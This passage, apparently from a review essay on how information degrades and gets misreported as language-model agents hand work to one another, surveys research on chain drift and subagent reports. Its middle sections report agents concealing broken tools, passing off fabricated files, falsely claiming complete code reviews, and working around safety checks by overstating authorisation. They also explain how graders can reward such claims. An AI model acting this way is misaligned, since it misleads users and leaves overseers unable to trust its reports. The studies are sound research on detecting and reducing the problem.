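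These two rates nearly explain why the notes stopped improving. If the note holds a share x of the facts, each handoff loses 0.11x and adds 0.14(1 − x). Losses and gains balance when x is 0.56, close to the 50 per cent that Liu found. So a chain can stall at about half of the facts even though most facts survive each handoff and every agent plays a fresh life. At 89 per cent a handoff, a fact from the first note would have only a 44 per cent chance of lasting through seven handoffs if nobody rediscovered it, although Liu describes the chains as good at carrying a conclusion.

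Wrong statements were rarer, at about 6 per cent of the facts in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes, but the next note repeated 60 per cent of them and corrected only 16 per cent. In the remaining cases, the next note no longer covered the fact.

### How far the results reach

Liu's worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. The paper has one author, and the code isn't public, so other researchers can't rerun the experiments as they stand. All but one of the six models come from OpenAI. The main argument depends on the two extra chains, which Liu ran on only some of the worlds for most models.

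It is also unclear how people would compare with Liu's agents. Tessler's players could write as much as they liked, had two lives each, and met the same levels as the players before them, so a note about one particular trap was useful to the next player. Liu's agents met a new layout every time. People might lose just as much information in Liu's worlds, or they might be better at guessing which odd details to write down. Liu points out that people could play the same worlds through a graphical interface, which would settle the question.

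### When the text itself is the message

Liu's writers often lacked the information they left out. In other experiments, the writer is given the whole message, as in Bartlett's, so any loss comes from retelling it.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had chains of models process each of 20 human-written texts 50 times. The models rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. The researchers measured tone, difficulty and length but not accuracy. Toxic language fell almost to zero within a few steps. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Texts drifted more when the instructions left more freedom, with "continue" producing the strongest pull toward a common result and "rephrase" the weakest. The models are now several generations old, so the particular directions matter less than the finding that a chain can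 pull texts in a direction that doesn't show in a single step. Difficulty, for example, was about the same after one step but changed greatly over many.

Losing rude language could distort reports. If a furious complaint becomes polite by the third retelling, a superior might underestimate how serious it is, even though nobody meant to soften it. Perez and colleagues didn't test reports, so this is only a possibility.

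*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy as models with seven to nine billion parameters translated short English documents into another language and back, for up to 100 rounds. A stronger model split each result into individual claims and checked them against the original. In one chain through Thai, the original news story said a court had fined a lorry driver because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, the story was about a bus that was fined $50,000. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it.

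The figure of fifty thousand appeared in all these versions, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. A reader who saw the same figure in two versions of a report might therefore wrongly conclude that the report was intact.

Accuracy fell with every language. In the news stories, with the better of the two main models, it fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Each round of the most complicated chain used two models and passed through four other languages. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only about 5 per cent of the claims in the text still matched the original. Repeated rephrasing in English, without translation, also made the texts less accurate.

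Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to slow the decline. One was a stricter prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or change details. The other was to lower the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, so losses at a handoff don't always compound. A model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same text every time, so once a text comes through a round unchanged, it can keep doing so indefinitely.

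*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human societies, tested the effect of instructions more directly. It reran a 2025 experiment in which 15 agents had passed on a message after being told to do so "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. Their path didn't differ significantly from that of messages passed on by agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the difference was fairly close to significant (P = 0.079), so the result doesn't show that the two groups were equally bad. The experiment also measured how similar the messages were in meaning, not whether particular facts survived.

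The audit treats the original instruction as a flaw because the 2025 experiment was meant to show how messages spread naturally. But someone designing a system of agents can legitimately use such an instruction as an easy improvement. Instructions helped in these experiments but did little in Liu's, probably because the tasks lose information in different ways. A careful writer can copy a sentence more faithfully when asked, but no instruction can make a writer pass on a rule it hasn't worked out.

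### Lost caveats

Accuracy scores can miss it when a claim stays roughly right but loses its limits. For example, "the drug helped some of the patients in this trial" may become "the drug helps patients". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

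That study covers a single round of summarising. A later summariser who reads only "the drug helps patients" can't restore the limit on that claim, because processing a summary can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality). For the same reason, the safety director couldn't recover the district chiefs' doubts about finishing by June.

### Taking over unfinished code

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied handoffs in more realistic work by interrupting a coding agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check whether a repair works. They interrupted the agent after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change in response to a failed test, which gave 181 handoff points. A second agent then took over the half-finished code.

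The second agent received the code alone, the first agent's full record, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as the files changed and the tests run. KC and Budathoki ran each case with three small open-weight models as the second agent. The table gives the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the median number of actions and results the second agent needed.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
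|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Full record | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Structured note | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

All three kinds of information saved a lot of work, because successors with only the code had to rerun tests and guess why the first agent had changed a file. The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The full record helped all three models significantly, but the notes clearly helped only Devstral. With Gemma, notes slightly reduced the success rate on tasks still unsolved at the handoff.

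The difference between the full record and the summary corresponds to Liu's loss from one compression. It is 1.1 percentage points for Qwen, 5.0 for Gemma and 5.6 for Devstral. KC and Budathoki didn't test whether these differences are statistically significant, and in about a third of the handoffs the code already passed the tests, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. The notes added roughly 3,000 characters to the successor's first prompt and the full record added about 80,000, yet for Qwen the notes preserved nearly all of the benefit.

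Success rates understate the loss, though, because a successor can often make up for a poor handoff by working longer. Qwen's test pass rate was about six points lower with the code alone than with the full record, but it needed more than twice as much effort. Liu found something similar in the weaker models, which rarely reached the goal with or without a full memory but got further with one.

The study covers one handoff, so it can't show how much repeated compression would harm software work. Coding agents also have some protection that Liu's agents lacked, because the code passes from one agent to the next uncompressed. But the handoff loses the reason for a change, the tests that failed and the ideas that the first agent rejected.

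### From a chain to a tree

Liu suggests that the results apply to systems that brief a subagent from an earlier brief, but the experiments tested only agents that work one after another. An orchestrator and its subagents form a tree, which only partly resembles a chain.

The resemblance is closest when subagents start subagents. In Anthropic's code-review example, the main conversation gets a summary of summaries if the reviewer relies on the verifiers' reports without reading their records. With three layers of subagents, a finding from the bottom layer goes through three reports to reach the main conversation. If each report kept a correct fact as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's notes did, about 70 per cent of such findings would reach it. This figure is only illustrative, because subagents may write longer reports and their findings are often simpler than a hidden rule.

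A tree also has three advantages over a chain. It is usually shallow, while Liu's chains had seven handoffs. The superior still exists when the report arrives, so it can resume the subagent and ask a question, whereas an agent in the chain can't question its predecessor. A superior also receives several reports at once and can compare them.

The last difference can help or hurt, depending on what the superior needs to know. Suppose an orchestrator has three subagents, and each report has an independent 50 per cent chance of including any given observation its subagent makes. If all three subagents notice the same bug, the chance that at least one report mentions it is 87.5 per cent. But suppose the bug appears as three small oddities, such as timestamps an hour off in three different files, and each subagent sees only one. The orchestrator needs all three to recognise a time-zone error, and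 the chance that all three are reported is 12.5 per cent. Each agent in Liu's chain at least sees a new life of the whole world, whereas a subagent that reads one file may never see enough to suspect that the other files matter.

None of the experiments described here varied the depth of a tree. *Lost in Delegation* placed subagents one layer below the orchestrator, and the other studies used a single handoff or a chain. A direct test could give Liu's worlds to trees with one, two and three layers, with the same number of lives in each, and check every report against the list of facts. It would also need a condition in which the middle layers can read the full records of the agents below them. Otherwise, if deeper trees lost more, the test could not show whether the extra layers or the repeated compression caused the loss.

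## Whether language-model subagents misreport their own work

When Liu's agents left things out of their notes, it was mostly because they had not yet worked them out. A subagent can also report success when its own record plainly shows that it failed, which would lead us to look for a motive if a district chief did it.

### Which human motives have a counterpart?

Human subordinates slant their reports to win promotion, escape blame, or protect their unit, or because they distrust their superior. A subagent that exists for one task has no promotion to win. During training, however, developers scored the underlying model's work and strengthened whatever behavior earned high scores. The subagent might therefore slant a report because similar reports scored well in training, even if it expects no reward for this one.

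Fear of blame could have the same kind of counterpart. If graders gave low scores to reports that admitted failure, the model may tend to leave failures out, whether or not it has anything like fear. Loyalty to a unit has the weakest counterpart, since a subagent has no budget or colleagues to defend.

A subagent also has no history with its orchestrator from which to learn distrust, but it can infer from its brief that bad news is unwelcome. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 invented requests, each with the output of a tool that had visibly failed, such as a crashed test run. Three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, almost never claimed success when the request was neutral or merely urgent. They claimed success in 85 per cent of responses when the request forced a choice of answer, and often when the user wanted the failure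 concealed. The groups of requests contained different tasks, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

### How training could reward false reports

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have it attempt tasks. A person, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* how this training could encourage false claims.

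On an easy task, the model does the work and reports that it did, so the grader rewards both. On a tedious task, the work may take hundreds of steps, but claiming to have done it takes one sentence. A grader who can't tell whether the model did the work gives a false claim the same score as a true one, and may give a lower score to a report that admits a gap. Training often assigns one score to the whole attempt, so a high score reinforces everything in it, including the false claim.

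Suppose a grader gives 1 for apparent success, 0 for a false claim that it catches and h for an honest admission of failure. If it catches a share d of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − d on average, so training favours false claims whenever

1 − d > h

If the developer catches 60 per cent of false claims (d = 0.6) and gives admissions a score of 0.2 (h = 0.2), a false claim scores 0.4 on average, twice as much as an admission. To remove this advantage, the developer would have to catch at least 80 per cent of false claims or give admissions a score of at least 0.4.

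The problem could arise even if the grader is never fooled. If a model finished every task in training, it would score as well by learning to always report completion as by learning to report what it did. The two habits would lead to different reports only after training, on tasks too long or tedious for the model to finish.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to misreport their work when graders reward the appearance of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to simulate tool results learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from the judge without improving its accuracy. The effect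 depends on the grader, though. The paper also cites a test in which a fixed persuasive answer, with no information about the task, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model.

Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes false reports. They note that OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, yet the GPT-5.6 models, released afterwards, still often misreported incomplete work. Either the training did not carry over to new kinds of task, or something else also causes the problem.

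### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took their question from research on human subordinates. They tested 11 models as agents on 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked. The instructions did not encourage lying. Another model judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | What the agent concealed | Average rate | Range across models |
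|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | That it could not open the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the needed information | That the file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | That it had used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There was no download tool | That the download had failed | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
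| The file to download did not exist | That it had not obtained the file | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two download tasks, agents also wrote a fake version of the file and passed it off as the real one, in 22 per cent of cases in one task and 45 per cent in the other. When the file didn't exist, GPT-5 never did this and always disclosed the problem. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception probably explains this. But GPT-5 concealed that a reading tool was broken in 62.5 per cent of cases.

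Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "upward deception", but their definition also covers honest mistakes, because it requires only that a report make the work look more successful than the record shows. But some of the logged cases are hard to explain as mistakes. For example, one agent searching for a drug dose recorded "Dose found: None" and then reported a specific dose with a plausible justification.

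### Reviews that skip files

The models Guo tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had set up the tasks to fail. Smyth and colleagues tested 12 newer models on tasks that the models could complete. In each of five scenarios, an agent had to review between 100 and 519 files, such as the code of a billing service, and write a one-page brief. All the files fitted in the agent's context window. Software checked whether at least one line unique to each file had appeared in the context window, and another model compared the software's findings with what the agent said it had reviewed.

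Agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the missed files. The combined rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

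The false claims concealed missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

In another experiment, six models did the same reviews with subagents either forbidden or required. The table gives the outcomes of 600 reviews under each rule, with counts calculated from the published rates.

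| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Missed files and admitted it | 66 | 12 |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 69 | 85 |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |
| Share of planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |

Smyth and colleagues stress that when subagents were required, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81 to 94 per cent. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading ones fell from 276 to 183. Delegation improved the reviews, but it also nearly eliminated admissions that a review was incomplete.

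One possible reason is that an orchestrator can disclose only the gaps it has found or been told about. If a subagent skips ten files and reports that its folder looks fine, the orchestrator may honestly tell the user that the review is complete. Smyth and colleagues didn't analyse the subagents' reports separately, so their results can't show how many gaps the subagents left out.

The rates probably overstate how common the problem is in everyday use. The researchers chose large, demanding collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

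### What developers report

Developers now test their own models for false claims of completed work and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. These results are harder to interpret for the newest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two models Anthropic released in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If an agent reports its work more carefully when it is observed, its system card would overstate the honesty of its reports in ordinary use.

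Anthropic reports in its September card for Mythos 5.1 that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Internal monitoring also caught rare cases of the model working around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, which is a false report about the agent's permission rather than its work.

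Smyth and colleagues quote two other cards from 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviours in coding work.

According to Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had Claude screen 886 everyday sessions in which a near-final Mythos 5 worked in Claude Code. The most common failure, found 41 times, was stating an unverified guess as fact.

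That is fewer than one case per 20 sessions, but in Smyth's tests Fable 5, which the same card covers, gave a misleading account of 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The first result counts guesses in everyday work and the second covers only long reviews that had already fallen short, so the two don't conflict. They show that a low rate of one kind of false statement is weak evidence about the rate of another.

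### How much of this is plain error?

These rates alone don't show that agents slant their reports, because an agent that hasn't noticed a failure can't report it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with 1,024 requests for facts, such as an account balance, that the agent could get only from a tool. The tool always failed, returning either an error or a status of "ok" with unusable content. The researchers scored the 688 requests that the tool was designed to answer.

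When told to base its answer on the tool's result, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, answered dishonestly in 14.1 per cent of cases. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error and 45.3 per cent when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. The average over the six kinds of hidden failure was about 19 per cent. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model reports failures it is told about but goes wrong when it has to infer them.

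Their count of dishonest answers also includes some that look careless. For example, they count an agent as fabricating when it reports a balance of "#Zx!!" copied from a corrupted result, but an agent trying to look successful would surely have invented a number.

Agents make similar mistakes in real coding work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. One agent in their collection reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from six to 14, when it had grown to ten, an error that did not make the agent look better. Another agent's code passed 225 tests, but the agent sent it to the wrong place and reported "Done". Smyth and colleagues describe agents that read a faulty proof, restated the faulty step in its usual correct form without noting the change, and then certified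 the proof.

However, error doesn't explain every misreport. In Zhu's tests, models claimed success despite visible failures when the request pressed them for an answer. This is compatible with Sethi's result if models report visible failures honestly only when the request allows it.

As with human reports, the direction of the errors would help show whether agents are merely careless, since careless agents should understate their work about as often as they overstate it. In a separate collection of 339 claims, Yang and colleagues found that 69 per cent overstated success. But they collected those claims from conversations in which a user had objected, and users seldom object that an agent did more than it reported. Smyth's scoring has no category for understatement, so neither study can settle whether carelessness explains the errors.

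Error and training pressure can also combine. An agent that has lost track of which files it has read must guess, and training may have made it most likely to guess "all of them".

### Telling a false report from a short one

A false report contains a claim that the record contradicts, so a reader with the record can identify it. A report that doesn't mention a failure is harder to judge, because an honest summary may also leave one out for lack of space. Such a report is as ambiguous as the district chief's "minor faults".

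Many of Guo's tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list of options, which left nowhere to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, concealment fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for a DeepSeek model, from 95 to 72.5 per cent for Kimi K2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for GLM-4.5. These are reductions of about a quarter to almost half.

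Sethi and colleagues made their agent state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, and gave it a list of what counted as failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent, which suggests that the model could recognise most of the hidden failures when prompted to check.

Smyth and colleagues also asked fairly directly, by telling agents to report how they had scoped the review, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading. This is probably because Sethi's agent had to classify one result it had just received, whereas Smyth's agents had to account for hundreds of files over a long session. Lack of space is a poor explanation, since claiming to have read everything takes about as many words as admitting otherwise.

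The agent admitted the problem in every case in Yang's collection because the researchers selected cases that contained an admission. The collection therefore can't show how often challenged agents admit a false claim rather than deny or defend it.

A cleaner experiment would take a finished subagent whose record contains a known failure and resume several copies of it from the same point. One copy would write the usual summary, another would write one ten times as long, and another would answer the question "Did anything fail?" A model that had done none of the work would also summarize the record at the usual length.

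If a failure appears in the long summary but not the short one, the agent probably left it out to save space. If the long summary omits it but the agent reports it when asked directly, the agent had the information and either misjudged its importance or avoided mentioning it. If the agent denies the failure, that is a false report. If the fresh model omits the same failure, a tendency to protect one's own work can't be the main reason. The direct question might hint that something went wrong, so the experiment would also need copies with no failure in their records, to measure how often agents report failures that never happened.

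### How far an orchestrator can trust a report

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the director knows exactly how far the chief wants to inflate his rating and discounts his words accordingly. An orchestrator doesn't know how far a subagent tends to inflate its reports, because each subagent is new and has no track record. A false report of success also looks the same as a true one.

Smyth's results give a rough idea of how reliable such a report is. If every agent that touched all the files claimed a complete review, then among agents working without subagents, as most subagents do, 258 claims would be true and 207 false. A claim would therefore be right 55 per cent of the time at best. The figure applies only to long and tedious reviews, but those are the tasks an orchestrator is most likely to delegate.

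Orchestrators sometimes catch subagents' mistakes. *Section 4a*, a digest of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that the company's staff reported favourably on the model's resilience to subagents' wrong conclusions. But *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator accepted a subagent's report of a successful installation without independently checking it.

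Orchestrators can also make a subagent's report less accurate. In one of Yang's cases, an app played no sound, and a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the orchestrator told the user as fact that the component carried no audio and caused the silence, although nothing in the record had isolated the cause. It had dropped the subagent's doubt, an example of the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described in human organisations.

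An orchestrator and its subagents are often copies of one model, which may make the problem worse. Sethi and colleagues cite research showing that models acting as judges favour text that resembles their own. If orchestrators do this too, it would be these systems' closest equivalent to loyalty to a unit, though it would affect the orchestrator reading the report rather than the subagent writing it.

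Developers could train orchestrators to combine reports better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys ways to train teams of agents by scoring what they do. It divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Developers can reward the quality of the combined result, how well the orchestrator split the task and how much time it saved by working in parallel.

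It is hard to decide which agent deserves credit for a team's result. If every agent receives the team's score, a subagent whose false report did no harm gets the same score as one whose accurate report decided the outcome. A finer method would estimate how the result would have changed without a particular message. Zhang labels only two of the 84 works in his collection as assigning credit to individual messages, and only one of them explicitly makes such an estimate.

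Rewarding an orchestrator for combining subagents' reports well raises the same grading problem one tier higher. A grader who reads only the final answer can't tell whether the orchestrator checked a subagent's claim or just repeated it. To reward checking, the grader needs tasks with known answers, and some of these tasks must include false reports from subagents so that an orchestrator that accepts every report scores lower.

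## Ways to keep messages accurate across tiers, and what they cost

To check a report, an orchestrator needs something to compare it with. Heads of human organisations have the same problem, and several of their remedies give them a source other than the sender.

### Second sources against slant

Suppose the safety director suspects her district chiefs of playing down blocked exits. The fire brigade also visits restaurants, so she can use it as an overlapping channel and compare its list with theirs. She can also phone a few inspectors directly or send in an auditor from outside the department. These sources help against slant because they have different motives from the chiefs, and a chief who knows about them has less to gain from hiding a fault. They help against compression only when they happen to keep something that the chiefs' reports dropped.

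Downs defended such channels but also described a drawback. He says any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create another, and gives the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office as examples. An auditor's office has its own tiers, so its reports can also lose content or become slanted. Downs also expects top officials to go to great lengths to avoid attracting an outside investigation, so a department that fears the auditor may put its effort into looking unremarkable.

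Herbert Kaufman, who had described the diaries and inspections of the Forest Service, later studied with Michael Couzens what the leaders of US bureaus learned about their subordinates' conduct. Their book, *Administrative Feedback* (1973; reviewed in Marini 1977), covers only part of the problem of control loss. A director may fail to get her way because she doesn't know that inspectors are ignoring her, or because she knows but can't stop them. Extra channels can help only with the first problem.

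In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs adds a remedy that needs no second source. A general was once a lieutenant and remembers how he slanted his own reports, so he can allow for the same habit in his lieutenants. This takes almost no extra effort, but its accuracy depends on how well the superior knows each sender. Suppose three chiefs overrate their districts by 0, 10 and 20 points, and the director, who knows only the average, subtracts ten points from each rating. The honest chief's rating is now ten points too low, the second chief's is correct, and the third's is still ten points too high. Chiefs who expect the discount can also inflate their ratings further.

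Discounting may work better on language models in this respect, because a subagent normally has no memory of how orchestrators treated earlier reports and so can't raise its claims to offset a discount. A developer could measure how often a model overclaims and put the figure in the orchestrator's instructions. The figure would stay roughly valid until the next version of the model. In Smyth's long reviews, a lone agent's claim to have read everything was right 55 per cent of the time at best. That figure would give an orchestrator reason to doubt the claim, but wouldn't show which files the agent had skipped.

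### Copies of one model share errors

An orchestrator can create overlapping channels by giving several subagents the same job. But the subagents are often copies of one model, so they may all make the same mistake.

Suppose each reviewer misses one defect in five. If their misses are independent, three reviewers all miss a given defect only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of their misses happen because the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of bug, all three miss a defect about 10.1 per cent of the time. Adding more copies can't bring that rate below 10 per cent.

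Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate a limit on how far voting among copies can reduce errors. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability ε, any two copies' errors have correlation ρ, and the shared errors come from a cause that affects every copy at once. The majority is then wrong at least ρε of the time, however many copies vote. With illustrative values of 5.5 per cent for ε and 0.12 for ρ, this floor is 0.7 per cent, so voting is still well worthwhile. With the same correlation but a different pattern of shared errors, the floor could be as high as 3.1 per cent.

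Agreement among copies of a model is much weaker evidence when they have read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, debate multiple-choice exam questions for three rounds. All five ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent when five copies answered separately. An orchestrator that treats agreement as confirmation should keep its subagents from seeing one another's answers until they have reported.

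Mixing different models in a team can make their errors overlap less, but it helps only if the added models are also good at the task, and the results so far are disappointing. Adding a Qwen model to the Llama team reduced the overlap in errors, yet the accuracy of the team's vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing test. Those under an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

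### Outside checks that don't depend on opinion

A test that runs a program and records whether it works has neither a motive nor the model's blind spots. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper includes a simple model of why this matters. In each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the share after one more round is

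p + (1 − p)a − pb

and further rounds move it toward a/(a + b). Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, so the share tends toward 75 per cent. A team that starts at 80 per cent falls to 78 per cent after one round, so discussion makes it worse. Now let the agents change an answer only if the change passes a test, which accepts 90 per cent of the good changes and 5 per cent of the bad ones. The same team rises to 85 per cent after one round and heads toward 98 per cent.

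The model assumes that a and b don't depend on what the other agents believe, but the debates suggest they do. In a small trial on 80 Python problems with software checks, discussion beat a control with irrelevant messages by 8.7 points, but the interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8. Outside tests are also available only for some kinds of work. A program can check that code runs, but not that a summary of a customer's complaint is fair.

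For other work, developers often use another agent as the checker. *NORA* (2026), an account of a research system for spatial data science, describes giving each specialist agent its own context window, partly to separate the agent that judges the work from the one that produced it. In Anchan and Sen's model, a checker that would catch a share q of errors catches only q(1 − r) if its judgement depends to a degree r on the same causes as the original work. With q at 0.8 and r at 0.5, it would catch 40 per cent of errors. They think r is smaller for a checker with a fresh context than for an agent rereading its own work, but they call this plausible but not established.

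### Messages that need no retelling

*Inside Bureaucracy* also proposes distortion-proof messages, which use predefined terms and easily counted facts so that the middle tiers have nothing to reword. A simple example is a standard form on which the inspectors record the number of blocked exits.

Such a form would have prevented some of the errors that Srivastava and colleagues traced to briefs. In one case, an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 asked a subagent to write a program for reviewing contracts, but didn't say that the contract would arrive in a field called "file_data". The subagent's code looked for three other names, so the finished program never read a contract. The orchestrator had sent its instructions as free text under two headings, task and context. Software could have copied the customer's field names into a third heading without any model rewriting them. A name was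 lost in at least 29 of 292 builds. That number is a minimum because names that arrived after the subagent had written the code were counted as the subagent's own mistakes.

Fixed messages work best when they can include everything the next agent needs. In an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, agents solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of a million moves without an error. They voted on each move, and every handoff included the position of every disk. Anchan and Sen calculate that handoffs in a million-step task can fail only about once in a million times, a rate that a complete list of positions can achieve and a summary almost certainly can't.

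Few jobs have a state that compact. A form prevents garbling, but it has room only for what its designer expected to matter, so it can't prompt an agent to record anything unexpected. In KC and Budathoki's study of handoffs between coding agents, structured notes did no better overall than free-form summaries.

A report can also pass on facts instead of a verdict, so that the reader can combine them with facts from elsewhere. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested what happens when agents mostly exchange verdicts. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five knew four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also knew two of another six that favoured the right one. A single copy given all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens. The five copies debating chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing,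 and used 23,604 tokens. Every agent mentioned both of its extra criteria in only 6 per cent of cases. About 79 per cent of the opening answers named the wrong candidate, and when all five agents agreed on that candidate, an agent changed its answer only 4.4 per cent of the time.

Reporting facts takes more space than reporting a verdict, and the reader has to combine the facts. A reader who asks questions first can get only the facts that matter, as in Chu and Shen's lookup task, but the exchange there used about 2.6 times as many tokens as reading a message.

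*AOrchestra* (2026) compares three kinds of brief on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools. Subagents did best when the orchestrator selected and condensed the relevant history. With only the task instruction, they lacked clues from earlier steps, and with the whole history, they often received irrelevant material. The sample is small and the developers were testing their own system, but the result is a reason not to pass subagents the whole conversation every time.

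### Keeping the record within reach

A subagent can save its full results in a file and report only where the file is, which developers call passing by reference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this for test logs, search results and history from before a compaction. The agent keeps a short description of the file, a pointer to it and a note of its size in its context window, and can then search the file or read part of it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that writing long tool output to files reduced the number of forced summaries. Wu and Gartner recommend putting raw output into storage first, except for small, well-structured results, because it would otherwise crowd out more useful text.

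*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system whose agents turn a branch of mathematical physics into proofs that a computer can check. The orchestrator attaches read-only notes to a brief, such as a scout's memo on useful existing results, or a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. Subagents return their work as files. The list of false statements preserves ideas that an earlier agent has ruled out, which handoffs between coding agents often lose.

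Storing evidence in files creates new ways to fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a failed write must produce an explicit error, since otherwise the pointer leads nowhere, and that agents writing at the same time must not overwrite each other's evidence. A pointer must not give an agent access to files outside its permissions, and deleting a file breaks every pointer to it in older transcripts. The most basic weakness is that an agent may never open the file, just as a director may never read the 600 forms in the next room unless something prompts her to.

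A superior can also consult the full record of a subordinate's work. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a parent agent works from its subagents' full transcripts, including every tool call, as well as their short debriefs. It can start a new subagent with new advice or resume an earlier one where it stopped, with more turns. The parent and its subagents share a budget of 50 model calls, so each call the parent uses for supervision leaves one fewer for the work.

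Rewriting each summary from the full record is the most direct remedy for repeated compression. In Liu's hardest-hit worlds, it recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. However, the extra reading grows with the length of the chain. If n agents work one after another and each produces a record of the same length, ordinary writers read n − 1 new records in all. Writers who start from the full record read 1, then 2, and so on up to n − 1, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. That is n/2 times as much reading, or four times as much for a chain of eight.

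### What ten subagents cost to read

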